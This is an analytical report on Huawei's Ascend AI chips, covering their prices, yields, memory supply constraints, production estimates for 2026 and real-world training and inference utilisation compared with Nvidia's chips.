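Chinese companies can also buy weaker Nvidia products that comply with the export controls. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards with a combined list price above $35 billion. That is about $12,000 per card, about the same as a 950PR.

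### How reliable are these prices?

Almost all the Huawei prices are quotes that anonymous sources described to reporters. The September figures for the 950DT are "indicated" prices, so contract prices may differ, and Huawei did not comment on them. Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had issued no news of price rises and warned investors against rumours, but it did not quite deny that prices had risen.

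Reuters and Bloomberg both report that the 950DT's price reached about 250,000 yuan, though they differ on how quickly it rose. Bloomberg cites its own source, so its report is better corroboration than the other articles that repeat the price, most of which trace back to the Reuters report. The figure is probably a fair estimate of what an ordinary large customer was quoted in September.

Reported prices for the 950PR differ by up to about a factor of two. Around its launch, Reuters' sources expected it to sell for 50,000 to 70,000 yuan, while Tom's Hardware, citing BigGo Finance, reported 111,000 yuan for the Atlas 350 card. The higher figure may be a list price for a single finished card, and the lower ones may be bulk prices for large customers.

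Large customers may also get discounts. Deutsche Bank estimates that DeepSeek pays less for Huawei's chips than its rivals do, according to Freedom Bunker, which doesn't say how much less. A hypothetical 20% discount would bring a 950DT down to about $30,000. But the September prices are all given as "above" a round number, so some customers were already paying more than that number.

### Paper performance per dollar

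Epoch AI calculated that the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, but no more bandwidth per dollar. It assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT because no authoritative price existed. That assumption was reasonable when the June price was about $23,000, but Huawei's later price increases have made it too low.

The next table repeats the calculation with the September prices and adds the cheaper Ascend chips. It shows how much rated performance and memory $1,000 buys with each chip.

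| Chip and price | FP16, TFLOP/s | FP4, TFLOP/s | Bandwidth, GB/s | Memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 at $40,000 | 56 | 338 | 200 | 7.2 |
| H200 at $27,000 | 37 | none | 178 | 5.2 |
| 950DT at $20,000 (Epoch AI's assumption) | 24 | 100 | 200 | 7.2 |
| 950DT at $37,300 | 13 | 54 | 107 | 3.9 |
| 950PR at $12,000 | 41 | 167 | 133 | 10.7 |
| 910C at $16,400 | 48 | none | 195 | 7.8 |

At the September price, the B300's advantage per dollar over the 950DT grows to 6.3 to 1 in FP4 arithmetic and 1.9 to 1 in bandwidth. FP4 is the format that favours the B300 most, because Nvidia's chip is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, while Huawei's is only twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8. In FP8 or FP16, the B300's advantage per dollar is a little over 4 to 1.

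Huawei's newest chip is its worst value on every measure in the table. The 950PR costs a third as much as that chip for the same arithmetic, which reduces the B300's advantage in value to 2 to 1 in FP4 and 1.5 to 1 in bandwidth. If the Atlas 350's lower rating is correct, the FP4 figure becomes 2.6 to 1, and at the card's reported price of 111,000 yuan it becomes 3.6 to 1.

The 910C comes closest to the B300 in performance per dollar. The B300 provides only 1.2 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar and practically the same bandwidth. But the 910C has no native FP4 or FP8. If it reads 8-bit weights, it needs twice the bandwidth to generate text as fast as a B300 that reads 4-bit weights. The B300 would then have a 2-to-1 advantage in effective bandwidth per dollar, unless the Chinese operator stores the weights in 4 bits and has the chip unpack them.

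A company that runs language models can save money by using a different chip for each stage. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, which mostly needs arithmetic, and the 950DT for decode, which mostly needs bandwidth. When each chip is used for its intended stage, the B300's advantage per dollar on paper is about 2 to 1 in prefill and 1.9 to 1 in decode. The 6.3 to 1 figure applies only to a buyer who does arithmetic-heavy work in FP4 on the 950DT, the most expensive Ascend for that work.

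Comparing chip prices alone also makes weak chips look like better value than they are, because it leaves out the server, network and building. Suppose these add $15,000 per chip, as in the earlier invented example. The B300's advantage in compute per dollar then grows from 2x to 3.3x over the 950PR in FP4, and from 1.2x to 1.6x over the 910C in 16-bit arithmetic. Its advantage over the 950DT barely changes, because the 950DT costs almost as much as the B300. The 950DT's higher price is easier to justify for a buyer short of space or power, and its links to other chips are 2.5 times as fast as the 910C's.

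The comparison depends as much on the B300's price as on the price of Huawei's chips. Freedom Bunker describes a calculation that assumes $50,000 for a Blackwell chip, and a 25% duty would raise the price of a $40,000 B300 to the same level. At $50,000, all of the B300's advantages per dollar would be a fifth smaller. Its advantage over the 950DT would fall from 6.3 to 5 times in FP4 and from 1.9 to 1.5 times in bandwidth.

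At unofficial Chinese prices, the order partly reverses. Last spring a B300 server sold for $1 million, or $125,000 per chip. At that price, the B300 offered 108 TFLOP/s of FP4 per $1,000, twice as much as a 950DT at its September price but less than a 950PR. It also offered less bandwidth per dollar than any of the three Ascends. The price of smuggled Blackwell chips has since about tripled, so at October's prices they offer less per dollar on paper than even the 950DT. Those who still buy them presumably value something the ratings leave out, such as Nvidia's software.

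### The Ascend 960DT

Huawei's next chips could soon change the comparison. In September 2026 the company announced it would launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter. It says performance will double. TecnoAndroid expects the 960DT to have 9.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, 2.4 times as much as the 950DT and more than the B300.

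Huawei has not announced a price for the 960DT, but its ratings imply the prices at which it would match a $40,000 B300. If doubling means 4 PFLOP/s in FP4, the 960DT would have to sell for about $12,000, a third of what Huawei now asks for the 950DT, to match the B300's FP4 arithmetic per dollar. It would match the B300's bandwidth per dollar at $48,000. At the 950DT's current price, the 960DT would offer almost 30% more bandwidth per dollar than the B300 but less than a third as much FP4 arithmetic.

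Buyers may have to wait until well after the launch date. Huawei put the 950DT on its own cloud service in August 2026. But according to UDN, its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said recently that large systems built from the chip were still in testing and would ship in volume around the end of the year. Nvidia's chips will also have improved by the time the 960DT is widely available. Epoch AI expects the Rubin Ultra, which it treats as Nvidia's main product in 2028, to have 9 to 18 times the FP4 rate of the Ascend 960.

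## What do low yields and scarce memory do to cost and supply?

Low yields add hundreds of dollars, or at worst a few thousand, to the cost of a Chinese AI chip. Scarce memory adds more and also limits how many chips Huawei can make. That limit is the most likely reason the price of the Ascend 950DT has risen steeply this year.

### Why large dies fail more often

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer, usually 30 centimetres across, and then cuts the wafer into separate dies. Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects such as dust particles and misprinted lines land more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to catch one than a small die. If D is the average number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of a die, the average die has D × A defects. The chance that a die has none is:

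> yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI applies this to Huawei's Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone chip, and assumes for illustration that 70% of the dies work. Solving the formula for D gives 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, an 800 mm² die, close to the largest that a factory can print, would have a yield of e^(−2.08), or about 12%. The yield is lower because the large die has 5.8 times the area of the phone chip, and all of it has to be free of defects.

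The next table extends the example to Huawei's AI chips. Morgan Stanley gives 78 dies per wafer for the 910C, and the other die counts are estimates based on the geometry of a round wafer.

| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies | Working silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 | 440 cm² |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 | 202 cm² |
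| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 78 | 18% | 14 | 92 cm² |
| Largest printable die | 800 mm² | 65 | 12% | 8 | 65 cm² |

The 910C contains two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and the 950 contains two of about 400 mm² each. On these assumptions, a wafer provides enough working dies for 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. Each 950 does less 16-bit arithmetic than a 910C, but a wafer's worth of 950s does more than twice as much as a wafer's worth of 910Cs.

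Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC's process is less mature than TSMC's.

Export controls keep SMIC from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it prints with longer-wavelength light and builds up the finest patterns in several passes. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a newer Kirin chip made with N+3, the process that Epoch AI believes SMIC also uses for the 950. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's comparable N6 process. But its finest wires appear to need quadruple patterning, while N6 needs only double patterning. The extra steps cost money and leave more room for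 misalignment.

The formula underestimates how many dies are usable, for two reasons. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies free of defects than random scattering would. An AI chip also consists of many identical units, so a maker can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip as a slower product.

### What a working die costs

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and most outside estimates for 2025 lie between 20% and 40%. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the yield of fully functional 7-nanometre chips at 20%, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. The bank Mizuho estimated about 30%, as quoted in Wccftech's *Huawei will likely sell over 700,000 units*. Morgan Stanley also expected 30% for the die that the 910B and 910C share, rising to 70% by 2027, according to Zafar's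 *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40% for the 910C and a target of 60%, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*.

These estimates may not all measure the same thing. Some may count partly faulty dies that Huawei can still sell, and a figure for the 910C may include packages that failed during assembly. SMIC makes dies for both Huawei and Cambricon, but Cambricon's largest dies yielded only about 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

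None of the estimates covers N+3. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) predicted that N+3 yields would be too low for large AI chips to be commercially viable. The firm's *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026) argued that smaller dies and advanced packaging could achieve reasonable yields. Huawei had already chosen smaller dies by May, and the 950PR had been in mass production since the first quarter. The March prediction now looks too pessimistic about volume, though Huawei could be selling chips despite poor yields because buyers have so few alternatives.

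SMIC's accounts don't show clearly how good its 7-nanometre yields are. Its gross margin fell to 19.2% in the last quarter of 2025, which the Chinese news site Sina blamed on 7-nanometre yields and SMIC blamed on depreciation, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026). The margin had recovered to 25.3% by the second quarter of 2026. Better yields could explain the rise, but so could the higher prices SMIC was charging for all kinds of wafers.

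The price of an advanced SMIC wafer is also secret. The company's average price in 2025 was $907, according to The Standard's *SMIC's profit surges 39pc last year*, but that is for the equivalent of a smaller wafer and mostly reflects older, cheaper processes. Huawei's purchases from TSMC are a better guide. At the roughly $170 per die estimated earlier, a wafer with 78 dies cost about $13,300. *The Fab visualizations*, an unsigned online book, claims that SMIC charged Huawei 40–50% more than TSMC did for an equivalent process, which would mean $19,000 to $20,000 per wafer. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) relayed a similar premium of up to 50% for 5-nanometre wafers.

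SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, suggested the opposite in August 2026, when he told analysts that there was still "a big gap" between SMIC's prices and those of industry leaders, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. He may have meant SMIC's prices overall rather than those for its most advanced process. A range of $10,000 to $20,000 per wafer allows for both possibilities. SMIC is unlikely to charge more than $30,000, which is the price of TSMC's far more advanced 2-nanometre wafers according to PhoneArena's *TSMC 1.4nm process node to require 45k silicon wafers*.

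The following table shows those wafer prices divided by the number of working dies per wafer. In each row, both chips have the same assumed defect density, so the smaller die has the higher yield.

| Yield of a 910C die | Cost per working die | Two dies for a 910C | Matching yield of a 950 die | Two dies for a 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $640–1,280 | $1,280–2,560 | 38% | $370–740 |
| 40% | $320–640 | $640–1,280 | 58% | $240–490 |
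| 70% | $180–370 | $370–730 | 81% | $170–350 |

In the worst case, the two dies account for 16% of a 910C's September price but only 2% of a 950DT's. Raising the yield from the worst case to the best would save about $390 per 950DT, or 1% of its price. Even if N+3 had twice the defects assumed here, the dies would remain a small part of the price.

Two reports don't fit this result easily. Zafar gives Huawei's cost as 50,000 yuan for a 910B and 110,000 for a 910C. At a 30% yield, the 910B figure would mean that Huawei paid more than $160,000 per wafer, over five times the price of TSMC's 2-nanometre wafers, so both figures are almost certainly selling prices. The Financial Times' report is harder to dismiss. It said the Ascend line first became profitable when yields reached 40%, which is surprising if a 910C's dies cost only $2,560 at a 20% yield. Fixed costs could explain it, because a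 new production line's equipment and engineering costs are spread over few chips. The wafers may also have cost more than $20,000.

### Memory costs more than logic

By the think tank's figures, SMIC was aiming to make 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2025. Even at a 20% yield, that would be enough for 400,000 Ascend 910Cs a month, but Huawei shipped only 812,000 Ascends of all types in all of 2025. SMIC may have missed its target, and it also makes phone chips and Cambricon's accelerators, but a gap that large suggests something other than logic dies limited production.

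In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) identify high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck. They point out that in trade talks with the United States, China asked for looser controls on HBM and the tools for making it. It did not ask for looser controls on lithography machines, which print the circuits, or for more access to TSMC.

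HBM is also expensive in China, though Mint's sources did not say exactly how many times more it costs on the grey market than outside the country. Epoch AI assumes $15 per gigabyte for smuggled HBM and calls that very conservative. The next table uses $15 per gigabyte as the low case and $60 as the high case. Like Epoch AI, it also assumes that 20% of packages fail. Each failure is expensive because the maker loses the working dies and memory in the package.

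| Cost per 950DT with 144 GB | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Two working logic dies | $170 | $740 |
| HBM | $2,160 | $8,640 |
| Parts lost in failed packages | $580 | $2,340 |
| Total | $2,910 | $11,720 |

The total leaves out packaging work, testing, the rest of the card and chip design. Even so, it is far below the September price of about $37,300. HBM would have to cost about $200 per gigabyte for the three items in the total to account for the whole price, so much of the price is probably a scarcity premium. In the high case, failed packages cost three times as much as the dies, so Huawei would save more by improving assembly than by improving SMIC's yield.

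### Where the memory comes from

China stockpiled HBM before the United States restricted its export. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung alone supplied 11.4 million stacks, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls on 2 December 2024 and the deadline for full compliance. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

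The stockpile was mostly 16 GB stacks of HBM2E, an older generation of memory. HBM2E suits the 910C but is too slow for the 950DT, whose 96 GB version needs four newer 24 GB stacks. Huawei therefore can't make the remaining stockpile last longer simply by switching to the newer chip.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, is the main domestic source of HBM. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's monthly wafer starts for HBM will rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. A smaller company, XMC, makes perhaps a tenth as much. HBM is harder to produce than ordinary memory because the maker has to thin the memory dies, stack them and connect them vertically, and one bad layer can ruin a stack. CXMT probably makes eight-layer stacks more reliably than 12-layer ones, so Epoch AI assumes that this year's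 950DTs have 96 GB rather than 144 GB.

Huawei works around the shortage with the 950PR, which probably uses memory similar to the LPDDR in phones. CXMT could already make LPDDR in large quantities when 950PR production began. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT's LPDDR5X in some of Huawei's phones, in a package dated November 2025, so its quality was good enough for a flagship product. In September 2026, CXMT announced mass production of a new generation of memory, including two larger LPDDR5X chips, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

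Because of the 950PR's low bandwidth, more LPDDR relieves the shortage of chips for prefill but does much less for decode.

### How Epoch AI gets to 1.5 million chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It bases this estimate on how many chips the available memory from each source could support. The H100-equivalents in the table are based on Epoch AI's method and the chips' published ratings.

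| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | LPDDR-like memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile left after 2025 | 280,000 | 221,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile spared by smuggling in 2025 | 150,000 | 118,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | about 880,000 |

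The stockpile figure is the number of stacks Huawei received minus the number it used. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. If a fifth of the packages failed, those chips took about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. Memory smuggled in 2025 met part of that year's needs, which left enough old stacks for another 150,000 910Cs.

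For domestic HBM, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei receives 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's. It also assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of the year, and that it takes five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. Together, these two timing assumptions reduce the estimate for 2026 by a factor of four. If CXMT increased production earlier in the year, Huawei could have made many more than 240,000 950DTs from domestic memory.

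The smuggling figures are the weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI treated the unusually high revenue of two Samsung memory distributors accused of smuggling as sales of restricted HBM, then divided it by a price of $15 per gigabyte. At $60 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent a quarter as much memory. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative. The 230,000 chips that depend on smuggling account for 18% of the H100-equivalents.

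Half of the units in Epoch AI's total, the 750,000 950PRs, come from Huawei's own plan, as Tom's Hardware reported it, and not from a calculation based on memory supply. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. This match gives the estimate less support than it might seem to, because the Journal's total and half of Epoch AI's both rely on Huawei's expectations.

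Logic dies are unlikely to limit supply. Making 1.5 million chips would take about 10,000 wafers a month, even at the lowest yields in the cost table and with a fifth of packages failing. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity for 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, figures they call conservative. Huawei would need about a fifth of that capacity, and less if it still had TSMC dies for the 910C.

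Huawei's 950PR makes up half of the units and 43% of the H100-equivalents but only 31% of the memory bandwidth. For a company that mainly needs decode, which depends on memory bandwidth, Huawei's output has therefore grown less than its chip count.

### What earlier forecasts got right

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends that year. IDC's later count was less than 1% higher.

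They were much more pessimistic about 2026. They expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They wrote that without more foreign memory, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends. Epoch AI's estimate is about five times their figure for domestic memory.

The forecast was wrong mostly about the 950PR. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them at scale, but Huawei designed a chip for the stage where low bandwidth matters least, and large Chinese companies ordered it. Their HBM forecast was close. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs from domestic HBM is slightly below their range, and all chips with HBM, including those that depend on the stockpile and smuggling, total 750,000, still fewer than a million.

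Huawei's plans changed too. In September 2025 it intended to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and 100,000 of a new four-die chip, apparently the 950DT, according to *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg article republished by Gulf News. Epoch AI expects fewer 910Cs than Huawei planned then, and three times as many 950DTs.

No full count for 2026 exists yet. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said recently that customers had installed more than 1,000 large systems of linked 910Cs in a little over a year, according to udn. If each system had 384 chips, they would contain more than 384,000 910Cs. Large systems built from the 950DT were still in testing. This casts some doubt on the estimate of 320,000 950DTs, although Huawei may have produced chips that are not yet installed. If Huawei made only the 100,000 950DTs in its original plan, the total for 2026 would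 fall to 1.28 million units, or about 770,000 H100-equivalents.

### A year's wait for the 950DT

Some recent customers for the 950DT will not get their chips until the second half of 2027 because large customers were ahead of them. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the chips, which is at least half of Epoch AI's estimate for this year's production.

A buyer at the back of the queue may get a chip that is no longer Huawei's best, because the 960DT is due early in 2027. Suppose the buyer has agreed to pay today's price, and a year of progress cuts the cost of equivalent compute by 30% (an invented figure). The buyer would then overpay by about $11,000 per chip and also go a year without the compute. If shortages push prices up instead, ordering early will have saved money. The contract terms and the number of orders in the queue aren't public, so it isn't clear which risk the buyers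 are taking.

The wait also means that the September price is no longer what a new customer would pay for a chip. Someone who needs 950DTs this winter has to buy another customer's place in the queue, rent them from a company that already has them, or accept a 950PR or a rival's product.

### Why the next chip costs more than the average one

Huawei gets as much HBM as it can from CXMT and XMC, its cheaper sources, and buys the rest on the grey market. Each additional 950DT therefore requires more grey-market HBM, which is the most expensive.

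At assumed prices of $15 per gigabyte for domestic HBM and $60 for grey-market HBM, the memory for a 96 GB chip costs $1,440 if it is domestic and $5,760 if it comes from the grey market. Epoch AI's split for 2026 is 240,000 chips with domestic HBM and 80,000 with grey-market HBM, which makes the average memory cost $2,520 per chip. Memory for one more chip, bought on the grey market, would cost $5,760, more than twice the average.

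Expanding costs even more if Huawei's own purchases drive up the grey-market price. Suppose that buying memory for another 40,000 chips raises the price from $60 to $70. Huawei then pays $269 million for the new chips' memory, plus $77 million more for the 80,000 chips it already planned to make with grey-market memory. That comes to $8,640 per additional chip, 3.4 times the original average.

Customers pay a price based on this higher cost even if their own chips contain cheap domestic memory, because Huawei can sell every chip at the going price. For the same reason, today's price is a poor guide to what it would cost many companies to switch to Chinese chips at once, which matters for the tampering limit discussed later. Companies are already switching. In a June survey by Bloomberg Intelligence, 60 Chinese technology executives said their firms planned to spend 46% of their accelerator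 budgets on local chips over the next 12 months, up from 30%.

The price of logic dies also rises with demand, though less steeply than the price of memory. SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and has raised prices several times. Another 10% increase in SMIC's prices would add at most $74 to the cost of a 950's dies. Losing wafers to other customers could hurt Huawei more. Zhao expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that could last until the middle or end of 2028, according to the Global Times article *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026). Much of the demand he has described is for power-management and other supporting chips, so the shortage may not affect the 7-nanometre lines as badly. On the government's instructions, SMIC is also licensing its advanced processes to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, and this should add capacity over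 time.

Domestic HBM will take longer to become plentiful. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's output to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it. Even after CXMT's planned expansion, domestic HBM would support only about a million H100-equivalents of Ascend production in 2028. That is little more than Huawei's total for 2026, including the stockpile, smuggling and the 950PR. Epoch AI roughly calculates that a much larger expansion of Chinese memory production could raise the figure to 12–18 million in 2030. This calculation relies on optimistic assumptions about factory capacity and on a chip for which Huawei has not published ratings.

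## How much of the paper performance is obtained in real work?

In large training runs, Huawei's chips do useful arithmetic at roughly 15–30% of their peak rate, and the higher figures come from Huawei. In inference (running a finished model for users), an Ascend 950DT does about 30–40% as much work as one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to data that DeepSeek released in December 2026. Both results depend heavily on software, so they can change within weeks on the same hardware.

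### Kernels, compilers and communication

Developers usually describe a model in PyTorch, a free programming framework, as a series of operations on large tables of numbers. To run an operation, a chip needs a kernel, a small program that divides the work among the chip's arithmetic units. A good kernel splits the tables into blocks that fit in the fast memory inside the processor and uses each block many times before fetching another. A poor kernel fetches the same numbers repeatedly, leaving the arithmetic units idle while they wait for data.

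A compiler saves more time by reorganising the whole series of operations. For example, it can merge two operations into one kernel, so the chip doesn't have to write an intermediate result to memory and read it back. When a model is too large for one chip, a communication library moves results between chips, ideally while they are still calculating. DeepSeek claims that its newest kernel for mixture-of-experts models could in theory run 1.92 times as fast as a simple one. Shan, Quilici and Chen infer from this that the simple kernel must spend almost half its time on communication (*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, 2026).

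Most AI code is written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei's equivalent is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). According to Zuo and colleagues, it has three layers that correspond to CUDA's: a driver that connects the chip to the operating system, a runtime that manages memory and schedules work, and libraries of ready-made kernels and communication routines. An adapter lets PyTorch programs run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, call the move from other chips "almost friction-free".

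Probably only programs that use standard operations can move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips without much rewriting. An Ascend chip has separate cores for multiplying matrices and for the simpler steps in between, and developers have to divide the work between them to get full speed. Kernels written by hand for Nvidia's chips therefore need rewriting. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that people in the field considered Huawei's software inferior to Nvidia's (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

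CANN has improved since then. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, only CANN and CUDA supported it properly from the first day, according to Shan and colleagues. Only CUDA had done so for DeepSeek's previous generation. But Huawei aims this work at major Chinese models, so its quick support for V4 doesn't show that a little-known model would run equally well.

The same article shows how much software can change a chip's results. On V4's release day, AMD's MI355X chip produced only one or two tokens per second for each user. AMD's engineers raised its throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days. Nvidia's B200 started from a much better position and still gained about 70% by early June. For more than a week, one of Nvidia's programs for running models produced corrupted output from V4 Pro without any error message. A comparison between two chips therefore partly measures how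 much work engineers had done on each by the time of the test.

### DeepSeek's failed training run

Training demands more of a computer system than inference does. Thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step, so slow links delay all of them, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains. A fault in one chip can also stop the whole run.

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese authorities encouraged it to train the successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. It couldn't complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model* lists the problems as unstable performance, slow links between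 chips and the limits of Huawei's CANN software. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

The Wall Street Journal later reported, apparently about the same episode, that DeepSeek had tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers and found the results inadequate. DeepSeek then used allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for some training tasks, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*. Two people in the semiconductor industry said that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia chips, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*. These accounts all rely on anonymous sources, but they agree that DeepSeek, one of China's best engineering teams, could not train its main models on Chinese hardware in 2025.

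### Huawei's results with its Pangu models

Huawei says it has trained a large model on its Ascend chips, which DeepSeek could not do. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (May 2025) reports that the company's Pangu team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of these chips, at 30.0% utilisation and 1.46 million tokens per second. At that speed, a run of 10 trillion tokens would take 79 days.

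An earlier version of the software achieved only 18.9% utilisation on about 4,000 chips. The team raised this mainly by reducing the time chips spent on communication, temporarily moving some data to the host computers' memory, and spreading the work of the model's experts more evenly. Without these changes, training on the same 10 trillion tokens with 6,000 chips would take about 127 days. Huawei's *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes similar tuning that raised a smaller model's utilisation by 35% relative to its starting point.

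The team also designed the model to suit the chip. It ran about 10,000 designs through a simulator and chose the one with the best predicted speed. Ascend chips have a lot of arithmetic capacity relative to their memory and link bandwidth, so wider models with fewer layers tend to use them better. In the simulations, a design with 61 layers trained almost 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66. A developer who brings an existing design to Ascend does not get this advantage.

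Huawei has also trained a conventional model, in which every token uses all the parameters. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports that it has 135 billion parameters and beats Meta's much larger Llama 405B on almost all major language tests. All three Pangu papers are Huawei's own accounts of its chips. They are good evidence that large training runs on Ascend are possible, but much weaker evidence of what a customer would achieve.

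### Is 30% really 30%?

The 30% figure is hard to compare with figures for Nvidia's chips, because companies count useful operations differently. A common approximation is six operations per token for each parameter the model uses: two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. Pangu Ultra MoE uses 39 billion parameters for each token:

> 6 × 39 billion × 1.46 million tokens per second ÷ 6,000 chips ≈ 57 TFLOP/s per chip

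Huawei's simulations were for the Ascend 910B, so the team probably trained on that chip too. The 910B has half as many logic dies as the 910C, so its 16-bit peak should be at most half the 910C's, or 390 TFLOP/s. That would put utilisation at only about 15%.

Part of the gap may come from Huawei using 910Bs with a lower peak rate. Another part probably comes from the approximation, which leaves out attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention made up about 2% of the operations in the model described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and 26.5% in a small model that *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes training on Ascend.

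The Beam report uses the same approximation for Nvidia's B300, so its results can be compared with Huawei's. Beam's developers achieved a steady utilisation of 21%, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Huawei's 15% is only slightly lower. At 21%, a B300 does about 470 TFLOP/s of useful 16-bit work. A 910C would do about 120 TFLOP/s at 15% and 230 TFLOP/s at 30%.

A reasonable range for training a large mixture-of-experts model on Ascend is therefore 15–30% of paper performance, if skilled engineers have tuned the model to the chip. A company with less experience could easily do worse, since Huawei itself started more than a third below its final figure. Beam's 21% is only one result and doesn't represent all training on Nvidia's chips.

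### Training on Chinese chips in 2026

One of the largest training claims for Chinese chips in 2026 concerns DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The Shenzhen government said in June that a Huawei-led team had adjusted all of them on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This was post-training, which refines a trained model and normally needs far less computation than training one from scratch. An article on the same run reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*).

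China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode*, a newsletter article, says the run achieved utilisation above 30% and completed more than 1,500 steps without interruption. The article is a weak source and Huawei took part in the run, so it does not independently confirm the Pangu figure.

Even if the claim is true, it shows little about reliability in a much longer run. If each step took 17 seconds, as in Pangu Ultra MoE's training, 1,500 steps would take about seven hours. Suppose each chip fails once every five years on average (an invented figure). A cluster of 1,000 would then have a failure about every 44 hours, so seven hours without one would be normal. A cluster of 100,000 would have one about every 26 minutes, and the software would have to recover from each one quickly.

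DeepSeek may soon provide a better test. It reportedly plans to train its V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips, according to a Chinese newspaper report from 3 November that cites several industry sources and is relayed in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Training would take place in 2027 with the Ascend 950 as the core hardware, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. But DeepSeek doesn't intend to use its planned cluster of 160,000 950DTs for training at first, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the German site Hardwareluxx. The two reports are compatible if DeepSeek starts with inference and later switches some of the chips to training, or buys others for V5.

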